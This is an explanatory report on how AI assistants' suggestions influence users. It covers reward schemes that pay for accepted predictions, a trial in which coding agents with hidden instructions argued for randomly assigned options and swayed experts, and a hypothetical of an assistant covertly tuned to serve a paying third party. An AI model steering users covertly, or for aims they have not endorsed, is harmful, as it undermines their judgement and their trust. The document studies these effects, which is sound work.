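# How suggestions from AI assistants influence their users, and which safeguards limit the influence

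## What counts as a suggestion, and how can it influence the user?

AI assistants predict what a person wants to write, choose or do, and offer the prediction for approval. They finish sentences in email, draft replies, rank products, write computer code and plan statistical analyses. A *suggestion* is any output that an assistant offers for the user to accept, edit or ignore, from the next word of a message to the plan of a research project. A suggestion can change the choice it was meant to predict. For example, a person who would have written something else may read the suggested text, find it good enough and keep it.

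*RE-AIMing Predictive Text* (Higgs, McCallum and colleagues, 2021) traces predictive text from typing aids for novice and reluctant typists to a default feature of smartphones and email programs. Its makers aimed for speed and accuracy and gave little thought to how it affected communication between people. Higgs and colleagues propose treating it much as health researchers treat a public programme, as an intervention that acts on people and needs testing for harm as well as benefit in ordinary use.

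### The forms a suggestion takes

An *inline completion* appears at the cursor while the user types, and a keystroke accepts it. Google built its version for email to reduce repetitive typing (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019, *Gmail Smart Compose*). A *ready-made reply* is a whole answer that the user can send with one tap. Google's first product of this type showed three short replies under an incoming email. By 2016, it helped with 10% of replies sent from the mobile version of Inbox, a Gmail app, according to *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016). Its successor, which Google announced in January 2026 in *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, drafts the reply in the user's tone.

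A *ranked recommendation* is an ordered list, such as Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought". A *proposed follow-up question* comes at the end of a chatbot's answer. A user who clicks on it lets the assistant pick the next question.

The largest suggestions come from coding agents, programs that read files and write and run code with little supervision. These agents now do statistical work. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes researchers who put their data in a folder, state a question and leave the agent to work; some may just ask it to "find me something interesting". The agent returns a result and a proposed method. The paper models the agent as a random mapping from a prompt *r* and a dataset *D* to an analysis *q*. The usual guarantee on a p-value, the standard measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no effect, holds when the researcher fixes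 *q* in advance. An agent that looks at *D* before choosing *q* breaks that condition. However, the researcher can replay the agent's selection, which they can't do with a human colleague's.

How much of a decision passes to the agent depends on where one draws the line between ends and means. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, people made most of the planning decisions (what to do) and Claude made most of the execution decisions (how to do it). In data analysis, execution decisions, such as which cases to leave out, can determine the answer. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has warned that agents' characteristic choices of analysis could influence what society believes about itself.

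The size of a suggestion also matters in everyday tasks such as writing email. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) summarises an experiment by Fu and colleagues that compared suggestions of single sentences with suggestions of whole emails. People who received whole emails became editors of the suggested text and finished faster, while those who received single sentences kept a stronger sense of agency and wrote more original text.

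### From prediction to training, and back

Smart Reply is old technology, but its designers documented each step unusually well. The system first *predicts* a reply to an incoming message *o*. A neural network selects, from a set *R* of approved replies, the reply *r* with the highest probability P(*r* | *o*), which it has learned from past email. The network strongly favoured "yes" and gave low scores to replies such as "I can't make it". Kannan and colleagues attributed this to the way people write email, agreeing more often than they refuse and refusing less bluntly. An assistant's *lean* is the option it favours when more than one is defensible, and Smart Reply's lean came directly from its training data.

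Next, the system determines whether to display suggestions and which ones. A separate model selected only about 11% of messages to receive any. The designers also removed near-duplicates and added a rule that puts a negative reply in third place if the top two replies include a positive one and none of the top three is negative. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the ten highest-ranked replies were all acceptances, but because of this rule the user saw two acceptances and one apology.

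The user then accepts, edits or ignores the suggestion. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people straight after they had written a short opinion piece with an inline assistant. The assistant's suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds. One participant called them "more like a default". Another described the interruption: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

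The rules that software uses to log a user's response to a suggestion can be crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a code-completion tool on its users' reactions, counts a press of the Tab key as acceptance. It counts any other edit, or ten seconds without a press of Tab, as rejection. A programmer who likes a suggestion but types it out in her own way is therefore recorded as rejecting it.

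Finally, the maker uses the log to *train* the model or to *personalise* what one user sees. The code editor Cursor closes the loop within hours. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post with two co-authors, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

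0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model gains by speaking up only when it puts *p* above 25%. The reward in actual use also takes account of the size of the suggestion and other factors. Cursor's model handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round. For its coding agent, Composer, the cycle takes about five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report. Such a reward pays for accepted predictions, and it pays equally well whether the model has improved or the users have become easier to predict.

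Cursor is quick, but other companies collect similar data. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) took effect on 24 April 2026 and covers individual accounts on its coding assistant Copilot, but not organisations' accounts. Unless the user opts out, GitHub may train on outputs the user accepted or modified, and it cites higher acceptance rates as evidence that such training works. An assistant can also personalise its suggestions without this kind of training. Gmail's suggested replies match the user's way of writing, while Google says it does not train its Gemini models on people's emails, as HotHardware's *Billions Of Gmail Users Have A Decision To Make* (2026) reports.

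### One draft, four kinds of influence

Suppose a nurse receives a job offer by email with a salary of $70,000. She had planned to ask for $80,000, and she was unsure about taking the job because she would have to move. Her AI assistant drafts a reply: "Thank you, I am delighted to accept. Could we discuss a salary of $73,000?"

*Anchoring* is the influence of a first value or option on a later judgement, even when the person adjusts away from it. The nurse finds the suggested $73,000 too low, changes it to $76,000 and sends the message. The log records her change as a correction, but she has still asked for $4,000 less than she intended.

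*Narrowing* is a fall in the range of options that a user considers, or that a group of users produces. The draft is written as an acceptance. She could have asked for a week to think, asked for help with the move, or declined, but with a finished letter in front of her she may never consider those options. The range can also narrow across a group even if no single applicant notices, because thousands of people who use the same assistant may each be happy with a letter that is nearly identical to everyone else's.

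A *preference shift* is a change in what a user wants that results from using the system. The nurse may want the post more after telling the hospital that she is delighted. She may also become less interested in bargaining after a year of drafts in which she asks for small raises. A preference shift is harder to establish than anchoring because people's wants change for many reasons. It is not necessarily harmful.

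*Manipulation* is influence that is covert or bypasses the user's judgement and serves an aim the user has not endorsed, though definitions differ. For example, a recruitment firm might pay the assistant's maker for every accepted offer, and the maker might tune the drafts to encourage acceptance without the nurse knowing. The draft's wording could be the same as before, so close reading would not expose the problem. The nurse would have to know who paid and how the maker trained the model. Users also cannot be relied on to notice manipulation. In its review of work on manipulative design, *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research in which people mistook some manipulative behaviour by chatbots for ordinary assistance.

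### Why acceptance proves little

If the nurse had sent the draft unchanged, that might have been *deferral*, which means letting the assistant's lean settle a decision that is formally hers. But she might also have wanted to accept at $73,000 all along, and the log entry would be the same in both cases.

Online shops had this difficulty long before chatbots. If a shopper looking at winter gloves clicks on a recommended hat, a simple count attributes the click to the recommendation, but someone buying gloves may well have searched for a hat anyway. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, tried to separate the clicks that recommendations cause from those that would have happened without them, using nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people. They found over 4,000 products on Amazon whose visits suddenly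 surged while direct traffic to the products recommended beside them stayed flat. Since outside interest in the recommended products had not changed, any extra clicks on them during the surge must have come from the recommendation. Dividing the extra clicks by the extra visits gives the rate at which the recommendation itself causes clicks. On this estimate, at least 75% of the recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway.

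The figure shows that click counts can be very misleading. But it concerns page views at one shop a decade ago, so it does not apply to drafted letters, where the share that the assistant causes could be much larger.

Acceptance rates are also a flawed measure of influence because the assistant's maker chooses when to show a suggestion. Cursor's retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative and the number of opportunities to make a suggestion stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The rate can rise because the model makes fewer low-confidence suggestions, even if its influence on users stays the same.

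Acceptance rates also depend on which part of a suggestion is counted. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied an assistant that drafts reports for security analysts, who check alerts for signs of an attack. The analysts reused its text, whole or in part, on 98 of 108 tickets (91%), but agreed with its verdict on only 67% and kept its recommendation on 69%. Even agreement may not show influence, because a competent analyst would often have reached the same verdict alone. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) avoids this problem by counting acceptance only where the advice differs from the person's own judgement, since no other advice can change a decision. This requires knowing what the person thought before seeing the advice.

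Users who reject a suggestion may still be influenced by it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) compared texts that people wrote with and without AI suggestions. The assisted texts were closer to the suggestions in vocabulary, structure and sentiment, and verbatim copying did not fully explain the resemblance. There was weaker evidence that they were also closer in meaning.

Studies therefore need a comparison group, and they must assign people to it at random, because people who switch an assistant on may differ from those who don't. One option is a *holdout group*, a set of users or occasions deliberately left without suggestions to show what people do unaided. Sharma and colleagues cite a trial on a Latin American shopping site in which 600,000 users either received recommendations for a month or did not. Recommendations raised page views per user by 5 to 9%. The other option is to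 give some people the opposite suggestion. The larger dataset that Bhat and colleagues analysed includes both kinds of comparison. In it, 462 people wrote about social media without AI, 423 with an assistant that favoured social media and 406 with one that opposed it.

The two comparisons measure different things. In an invented version of the job offer example, 65% of applicants accept at once when they have no draft, 70% when the draft accepts, and 55% when the draft asks for more time. The *flip rate*, the difference in how often people choose an option when the assistant favours it and when it favours the alternative, is 15 percentage points. Both groups had a draft, so this gap reflects the draft's direction and not the presence of help. Compared with the holdout group, the accepting draft raised acceptance by 5 percentage points and the hesitant one lowered it by 10. A company that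 offers only the accepting draft would see the 70% but could not work out the flip rate or the effect of either draft. It would not learn much by testing one version of the assistant against another either. Cursor did this with Composer and found that the newer version's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, but that result does not show what the programmers would have written by themselves.

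### What a safeguard may cost

Suggestions help people, and a safeguard that hides or slows them removes some of that help. Bhat and colleagues list the usual benefits: faster writing, fewer grammatical errors, more professional prose and a way past the blank page. Someone who finds writing hard may not write a letter at all without that help. The security analysts benefited even when they disagreed with the assistant, since they often cut its closing recommendation and filed the rest of its investigation. The gain in speed is less certain. Higgs and colleagues cite a 2016 study of smartphone keyboards in which reading and using the suggestions slowed people down on average, even though it saved typing.

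Proposals to limit the influence often include four safeguards. *Override* is the user's power to reject, change or switch off a suggestion, which the nurse used when she raised the salary. A *provenance label* is a mark or record that shows where a suggestion or passage came from, and sometimes who paid for it. The nurse could learn about the recruitment firm from such a label. Limits on exposure lower the *exposure rate*, which is the share of occasions on which a user is shown a suggestion. With such limits, the nurse would answer some emails unaided. *Rollback* returns a model, user profile or document to an earlier state, or reverses an action, but it may come too late for a letter that the hospital has already read.

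## Do people choose what the assistant favours?

Long before AI assistants existed, psychologists measured how a suggested answer affects people's judgments. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment with a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100. The wheel seemed random, but the experimenters had rigged it to stop at 10 or 65. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

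The strength of anchoring can be expressed as an index, which is the gap between the two groups' estimates divided by the gap between the two anchors. For the wheel it is

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55 ≈ 36%.

An index of 0% would mean that people ignored the number, and 100% would mean that their estimates moved as far as the number did.

### Why a first number has a pull

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result by *insufficient adjustment*, in which a person starts from the anchor, moves towards a more plausible value and stops too soon. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found evidence for this in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), but the starting values were ones that people supplied themselves. For example, someone who does not know when George Washington became president may start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and work upwards. People stopped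 sooner if they had been drinking or had to keep other information in mind, as one would expect if adjusting takes effort.

Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a rival explanation, *selective accessibility*, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997). To decide whether the true value is above or below the anchor, a person considers whether the anchor could be right and thinks of facts that fit it. Those facts are the easiest to remember when she makes her estimate. In a later experiment, people were quicker to recognise the names of expensive makes of car if they had just considered a high average price for a German car, and the names of cheap makes if they had considered a low one.

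More effort should help if people simply stop adjusting too soon, but if the anchor has brought mostly one side's reasons to mind, they need reasons for the other side. Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tried this second remedy in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), in which car experts valued a used car after hearing someone else's price. The price still influenced experts who first had to give arguments against it, but less than it influenced the others.

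Either process could explain why the nurse changed her assistant's figure from $73,000 to $76,000 when she had meant to ask for $80,000. She may have raised the number until it felt acceptable, or reading the draft may have made her think of reasons to ask for less, such as her lack of other offers.

Expertise does not remove the effect. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale let estate agents and students inspect a house and read a booklet about it, and varied the asking price in the booklet. Kahneman later put the anchoring index at 41% for the agents and 48% for the students. The students conceded that the asking price had influenced them, but the agents denied it. A column in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, says that an expert writing with AI can similarly notice that a particular suggestion is wrong but miss that her overall sense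 of the problem has shifted.

### Trust, effort and automation bias

The number on the wheel carried no information about the United Nations. An assistant's suggestion usually carries some information about the question, so following it can be sensible. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The user gets such questions right 60% of the time, her assistant gets them right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the assistant is right is

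(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32/0.44 ≈ 73%.

She should go with the assistant. This is deference to a competent source, and it depends on what she believes about that source. If she learned that the assistant had picked its answer by tossing a coin, she would no longer have a reason to trust it. Anchoring does not depend on trust, since the people in the wheel experiment believed the number was random and their estimates still moved towards it.

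A user may also follow a suggestion to save effort. Even if she doesn't think the assistant knows better, its option may look adequate when working out another would take an hour. If that is her reason, she should follow suggestions less often when mistakes have worse consequences or when checking becomes easier.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of watching and checking for oneself, so that the aid's errors become the user's. Trust in the aid and the wish to save effort can both cause it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied it with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). People with a reliable but imperfect aid made errors of omission, missing events that the aid had failed to announce. They also made errors of commission, following the aid's wrong instructions when other instruments, which they knew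 to be accurate, contradicted it. People who worked without the aid did better at monitoring.

An aid can help some users and harm others. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Andrey Povyakalo, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without software that marks possible cancers. For the 44 less discriminating readers, the software raised detection of relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most discriminating readers, it lowered detection of difficult cancers by 14.5 points, a loss that an average over all readers could easily have hidden.

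These studies could count errors because each case had a right answer. Professional work also includes choices between defensible options, where following the assistant can't be counted as an error. Experimenters have to vary what the assistant favours to measure its influence on those choices.

### The Anthropic trial

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, did this with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Anthropic, which makes the product they tested, published a summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, on 27 October 2026. The participants analysed data about an invented farming cooperative's advisory programme for farmers and recommended either extending it to all farms or discontinuing it. They worked for about an hour with the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.8.

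Each participant had to make four analytical decisions before making the recommendation. Turner (2026) reproduces the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*, a blog post about the trial. Participants chose whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, whether to assess the cooperative's full membership or only the farms enrolled in the programme, and whether to weight farms equally or by their production. They also chose between difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group of farms changed over time, and levels adjustment, which compares the groups' results after allowing for other differences between them.

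For each decision, including the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, the instructions also forbade falsifying data and required the agent to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its side. Participants did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

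On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time. If the agent had not influenced them, they would have chosen it about half the time, because a coin flip determined which option it favoured.

The flip rate follows from this figure. Call the options A and B. Let *a* be the share of people who choose A when the agent favours A, and *b* the share who choose B when it favours B. The share who choose A when the agent favours B is then 1 − *b*, so

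flip rate = *a* − (1 − *b*) = *a* + *b* − 1.

If the coin gives both leans equally often, the overall rate of following is *f* = (*a* + *b*)/2, and the flip rate is 2*f* − 1. With *f* = 0.86,

2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72, or 72 percentage points.

This agrees with the estimate Herdağdelen and colleagues report (p < 0.001). The formula works even if one option is more popular than the other, since *a* and *b* need not be equal.

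The flip rate better reflects the agent's influence than the 86% does. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the lean determined 72% of the choices, and people would have made the other 28% the same way whatever the agent favoured. Half of those, or 14% of all choices, matched the agent's lean by chance, which brings the total that matched to 86%.

The Ukrainian news report *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* (Obozrevatel) gives figures for how often people followed the assistant's suggestion for each decision. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to those rates.

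| Decision | Options | Chose what the agent favoured | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per operating cost, or crop yield per hectare | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting | By production, or equally per farm | 90% | 80 points |
| Method of comparison | Levels adjustment, or difference-in-differences | 82% | 64 points |
| Farms covered | Full membership, or enrolled farms | 81% | 62 points |

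The agent strongly influenced every decision, including the choice of method, where one would expect specialists in causal inference to have firm habits.

Many participants probably had no opinion yet when the agent stated its preference, since it did so before they had taken a side on 77% of decisions, according to KIberblick. But people who had already taken a side changed their choice 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them, according to Mediafax's Romanian report, *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. The 6% serves as a baseline because people sometimes change their minds unprompted. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the difference at 53 points (p < 0.001).

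The 60% probably rests on few cases. Fifty people made 200 analytical decisions. If the agent spoke first on 77% of them, participants could have taken a side beforehand in only about 46, and the agent would have opposed that side in roughly half of those. The effect is too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

### The final recommendation

The agent's lean had less effect on the recommendation itself. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of participants recommended this, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing it. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points, which is not statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level (p = 0.069).

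TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian report, says that this p-value comes from a one-sided test, although the confidence intervals that Herdağdelen and colleagues give are two-sided. A one-sided test looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, and when the result lies in that direction, its p-value is half that of a two-sided test. If the report is right, the two-sided value is about 0.14. The report also gives a one-sided p-value of 0.037 for a version that did not adjust for participants' characteristics, which is equivalent to a two-sided value of 0.074. Neither version would then be significant at 0.05 in a two-sided test.

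A rough calculation also suggests that the p-value of 0.069 is one-sided. With 25 people in each group, the difference between 54% and 36% has a standard error of about 14 points. For a 17-point effect to give that p-value, the standard error would have to be about 9 points in a two-sided test, or between 11 and 12 in a one-sided test. The main analysis could be more precise than the simple comparison, because it adjusted for participants' characteristics and counted a third answer, prolonging the programme. But a standard error of 9 points would still be very small for a study of 50 people.

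The agent had already influenced how the analysts estimated the programme's effect, so it would be wrong to conclude that they took back control at the end. When they decided what to recommend, they could weigh the agent's opinion against that estimate and the cooperative's target, which Obozrevatel reports was a 3 to 4% rise in productivity.

Suppose the programme raises the harvest per hectare by 5% and operating costs by 4% (invented figures). The increase in yield per hectare meets the cooperative's threshold, but yield per unit of cost rises by only about 1% (1.05/1.04 ≈ 1.01), which falls short. An agent that persuades the analyst to use one measure rather than the other has therefore largely decided the recommendation before anyone discusses it.

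Something like this seems to have happened. The leans on the analytical decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, whereas always guessing the more common answer would have been right for 61%. Herdağdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, meaning they had not committed to it in advance, and with so few people the 82% is imprecise. They also tested whether the agent's lean led people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. The difference was 23 points, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.110).

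### What the analysts remembered

The participants had paid attention, and afterwards they recalled most of their decisions accurately. Of those who answered the closing questionnaire, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced these people about as much as the others. According to KIberblick, people who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

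Participants' feelings of ownership and confidence were therefore poor guides to how much the agent had influenced them. The feeling of ownership had some basis, because they had chosen and could remember choosing, but they could not observe what they would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way.

When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The 15% includes everyone who mentioned the agent for any reason, although some news reports describe them as people who admitted taking their arguments from it. When a justification repeats the agent's arguments without mentioning the agent, a reader cannot tell where the reasoning came from, which is a problem for provenance labels.

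Repeating an argument does not prove that it caused the choice, because participants would use the same wording either way. Some may have found the argument convincing, and others may have gone along with the agent and given the first reason that came to mind when asked.

### How far the result carries

The trial used one task with synthetic data. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of experience in analysis. An agricultural economist might have had firmer views on how to measure a farm's productivity.

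The researchers also deliberately strengthened the agent's leans, so the 72 points do not estimate the effect of an ordinary session. An agent that mentions both options, or has only a mild preference, may have less influence. But ordinary agents also lean. Without an assigned lean, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. The trial's coin flips spread the agents' influence evenly over both options, whereas in ordinary use most analysts with the same task would get an agent that leans the same way.

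The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis because it gives the result they want, so a late plan offers less protection. This matters little for the 72-point effect, which would appear in almost any reasonable analysis. It matters more for the final recommendation, where adjusting for participants' characteristics moved the p-value across 0.05.

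Another 11 analysts worked without AI, but they were not a proper holdout group because they had chosen to do so and had less experience on average. Mediafax reports that they took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with the agent, and that six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. The agent may well have prevented errors, but less experienced analysts would probably have been slower and made more mistakes anyway, so these figures don't measure how much it helped.

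### When the advice is wrong

Both options in the Anthropic trial were defensible, so nobody could be wrong for following the agent. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) instead gave people advice that was nearly always false. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, people answered six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would be likely to invent an answer.

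In the first four experiments, people in the AI groups could ask for advice on each question. In the last, the advice appeared automatically, as it does with inline completions and AI summaries in search engines. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Participants | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 314 | 36% | 6% |
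| 1b: prepared wrong answers, on request | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money at stake | 812 (both rows) | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money at stake | 843 (both rows) | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, no money at stake | 853 (both rows) | 35% | 1% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, money at stake | | 39% | 7% |

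Experiment 1b repeated 1a because the live AI had failed to respond to about 10% of requests. It also measured how confident people were. When no money was at stake, people with access to AI were much more confident than those without it (an average of 75.9 versus 29.6) but answered correctly less often (10% versus 28%).

Where money was at stake, a correct answer earned $0.10, a wrong one cost $0.10, and declining to answer cost nothing. Answering therefore paid only if the chance of being right was above 50%. In the second experiment, people with AI and money at stake were right 17% of the time and declined 2% of the time, so they lost about 6 cents per question on average. People without AI also answered too often, but they lost 1 to 3 cents per question, depending on whether the accuracy figure includes the questions they declined.

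Money made people more careful. In the third experiment, which reminded people of the stakes before every question, money reduced how often people with access to AI asked for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 times out of six, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. Money also raised people's willingness to decline by a similar amount with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken this effect. Without money, people with AI were almost never willing to decline, and even with money they remained far less willing than people without AI.

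The most likely explanation for these results is trust. People expected the AI to know, and seeing an answer on the screen made "I don't know" look unnecessary. Saving effort explains the results poorly, because declining to answer was the easiest option, and in the first four experiments people had to make an extra request to see the advice. Anchoring in the strict sense also fits poorly, because most people seem to have adopted an answer rather than adjusted away from one.

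Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, following it cannot count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable, but the participants did not know that, and someone whose chatbot usually answers trivia correctly has some reason to trust it about a film. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were frequently right on the others. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often current assistants mislead people. They do show that people stop declining to answer when a suggested answer is available, and that they can't tell from the answer itself that it is invented.

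In a series of experiments summarised by Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave (2026) covertly varied whether the AI was right. People who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate and more confident, a pattern Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". Neither incentives nor time pressure removed it.

### Is it a loss of judgement to follow a sound argument?

The analysts in the Anthropic trial were in a better position than the people with the film questions, because they had the data and training to assess what the agent told them, and its arguments were honest. TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and methodologically sensible argument does not by itself mean giving up intellectual autonomy.

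This is a fair point about any single decision. An analyst with no view on weighting hears a good reason to weight farms by production and does so, as she would if a colleague had suggested it. She can defend her choice if asked.

But she would probably have counted every farm equally if the coin had landed on the other side, and she would have had a good reason for that too. Her reason supports the option she chose, but it does not explain why she preferred it to the alternative. Judging between two options requires comparing them, and there was often little comparison. KIberblick reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and that on 39% of decisions participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

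Two methods can be equally defensible and still lead to different recommendations, as the two measures of productivity did in the invented example, so letting the agent pick between them may do harm. An analyst who saw this could report both results and tell the cooperative that the answer depends on what it values. Turner also wants to be able to explain, before he puts his name to an analysis, why the choices fit his research question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. An analyst who has heard one sound argument for a method may be able to explain why it fits the question but not how another method might change the conclusions.

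The objection also leaves out the people who rely on the analysis. Suppose a ministry asks two analysts for independent assessments and both recommend extending a programme. Their agreement is reassuring if each weighed the options separately, but if both adopted the option the same agent favoured, the second report adds much less evidence than the ministry thinks, even if neither contains an error. KIberblick uses the trial to draw a similar lesson for organisations that treat a signature as proof of independent judgement.

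The objection therefore rebuts the claim that the analysts behaved foolishly or that the agent tricked them, but it does not support the assumption that an expert who approves each step has made the decisions herself. Nothing about the participants or the data could have influenced the coin flip, so the agent's lean must have caused most of the choices.

The experiment does not show why the agent's lean had this effect. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along. The switching result suggests that anchoring is not the whole explanation, because people who had already taken a side had their own starting point and still usually switched when the agent disagreed. But persuasion, trust in the agent and reluctance to argue with it would all produce the same 60%.

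Other experiments could separate these explanations. If an agent stated its preference without arguing for it, any remaining influence could not come from the quality of its reasoning. If participants knew in advance that a coin toss had decided which option the agent favoured, they would have no reason to trust its preference, though its arguments could still persuade them and its early statement could still anchor them. Having an agent argue equally well for both options would show what people choose when they can compare arguments. Asking for users' views before the agent gives its own would also help, and it is one way to make the power to override the agent more useful.

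## Do suggestions change what people believe, or only what they write?

The Anthropic trial recorded what analysts chose while an agent advised them, but people can follow a suggestion without believing it. A student might let an assistant finish her essay supporting school exams, hand it in, and dislike exams as much as before. To learn whether the suggestions changed her mind, researchers have to ask for her opinion separately afterwards.

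### The first experiment, in 2023

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-3, a model now several generations old, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others received inline completions from an assistant that either favoured or opposed social media.

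To make GPT-3 support one side, the researchers put a hidden instruction before each participant's text, but when a participant argued strongly for the opposite view, the model's suggestions supported that view instead. The researchers therefore added a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the full sentences that the model suggested supported the intended view.

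The assistants clearly changed the posts. People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the assistant that favoured social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

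The favourable assistant raised opinions of social media by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the critical one lowered them by 0.19. Each assistant shifted the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations, so opinions moved roughly two-fifths as far as the writing did. The comparison is approximate because a single survey question measures opinion less precisely than several scored sentences measure a post.

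Haste may explain some of the effect on the posts. Jakesch and colleagues scored opinions from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good). The assistant moved the score by 0.38 among people who wrote for less than 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But people chose their own pace, and the slower writers may have been swayed less because they had firmer views.

One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers did not ask for participants' opinions before the task. They left this out because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to defend it. Instead, they asked at the end what participants had believed beforehand, and these recollections also leaned towards the assistant's side, by 0.14 standard deviations. Some people may have adjusted their memory to fit their new opinion. The researchers found a similar influence when they repeated the experiment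 on a second topic, according to a Cornell University press release carried by Newswise.

### The 2026 experiments

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the experiments worked.

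In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. A second group received completions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them with the Tab key. A third group received no completions but read a list of the AI's arguments for testing before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed questions about testing with unrelated ones, to make the study's purpose harder to guess.

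People who had received the completions were nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than those who had written alone. The scale spans four points, so the shift was about an eighth of its length. An average shift of this size could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that half the participants moved a full point and the rest did not move.

The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the completions. If people had simply learned something new about testing, the list should have worked about as well. The information in the suggestions therefore cannot explain the whole shift.

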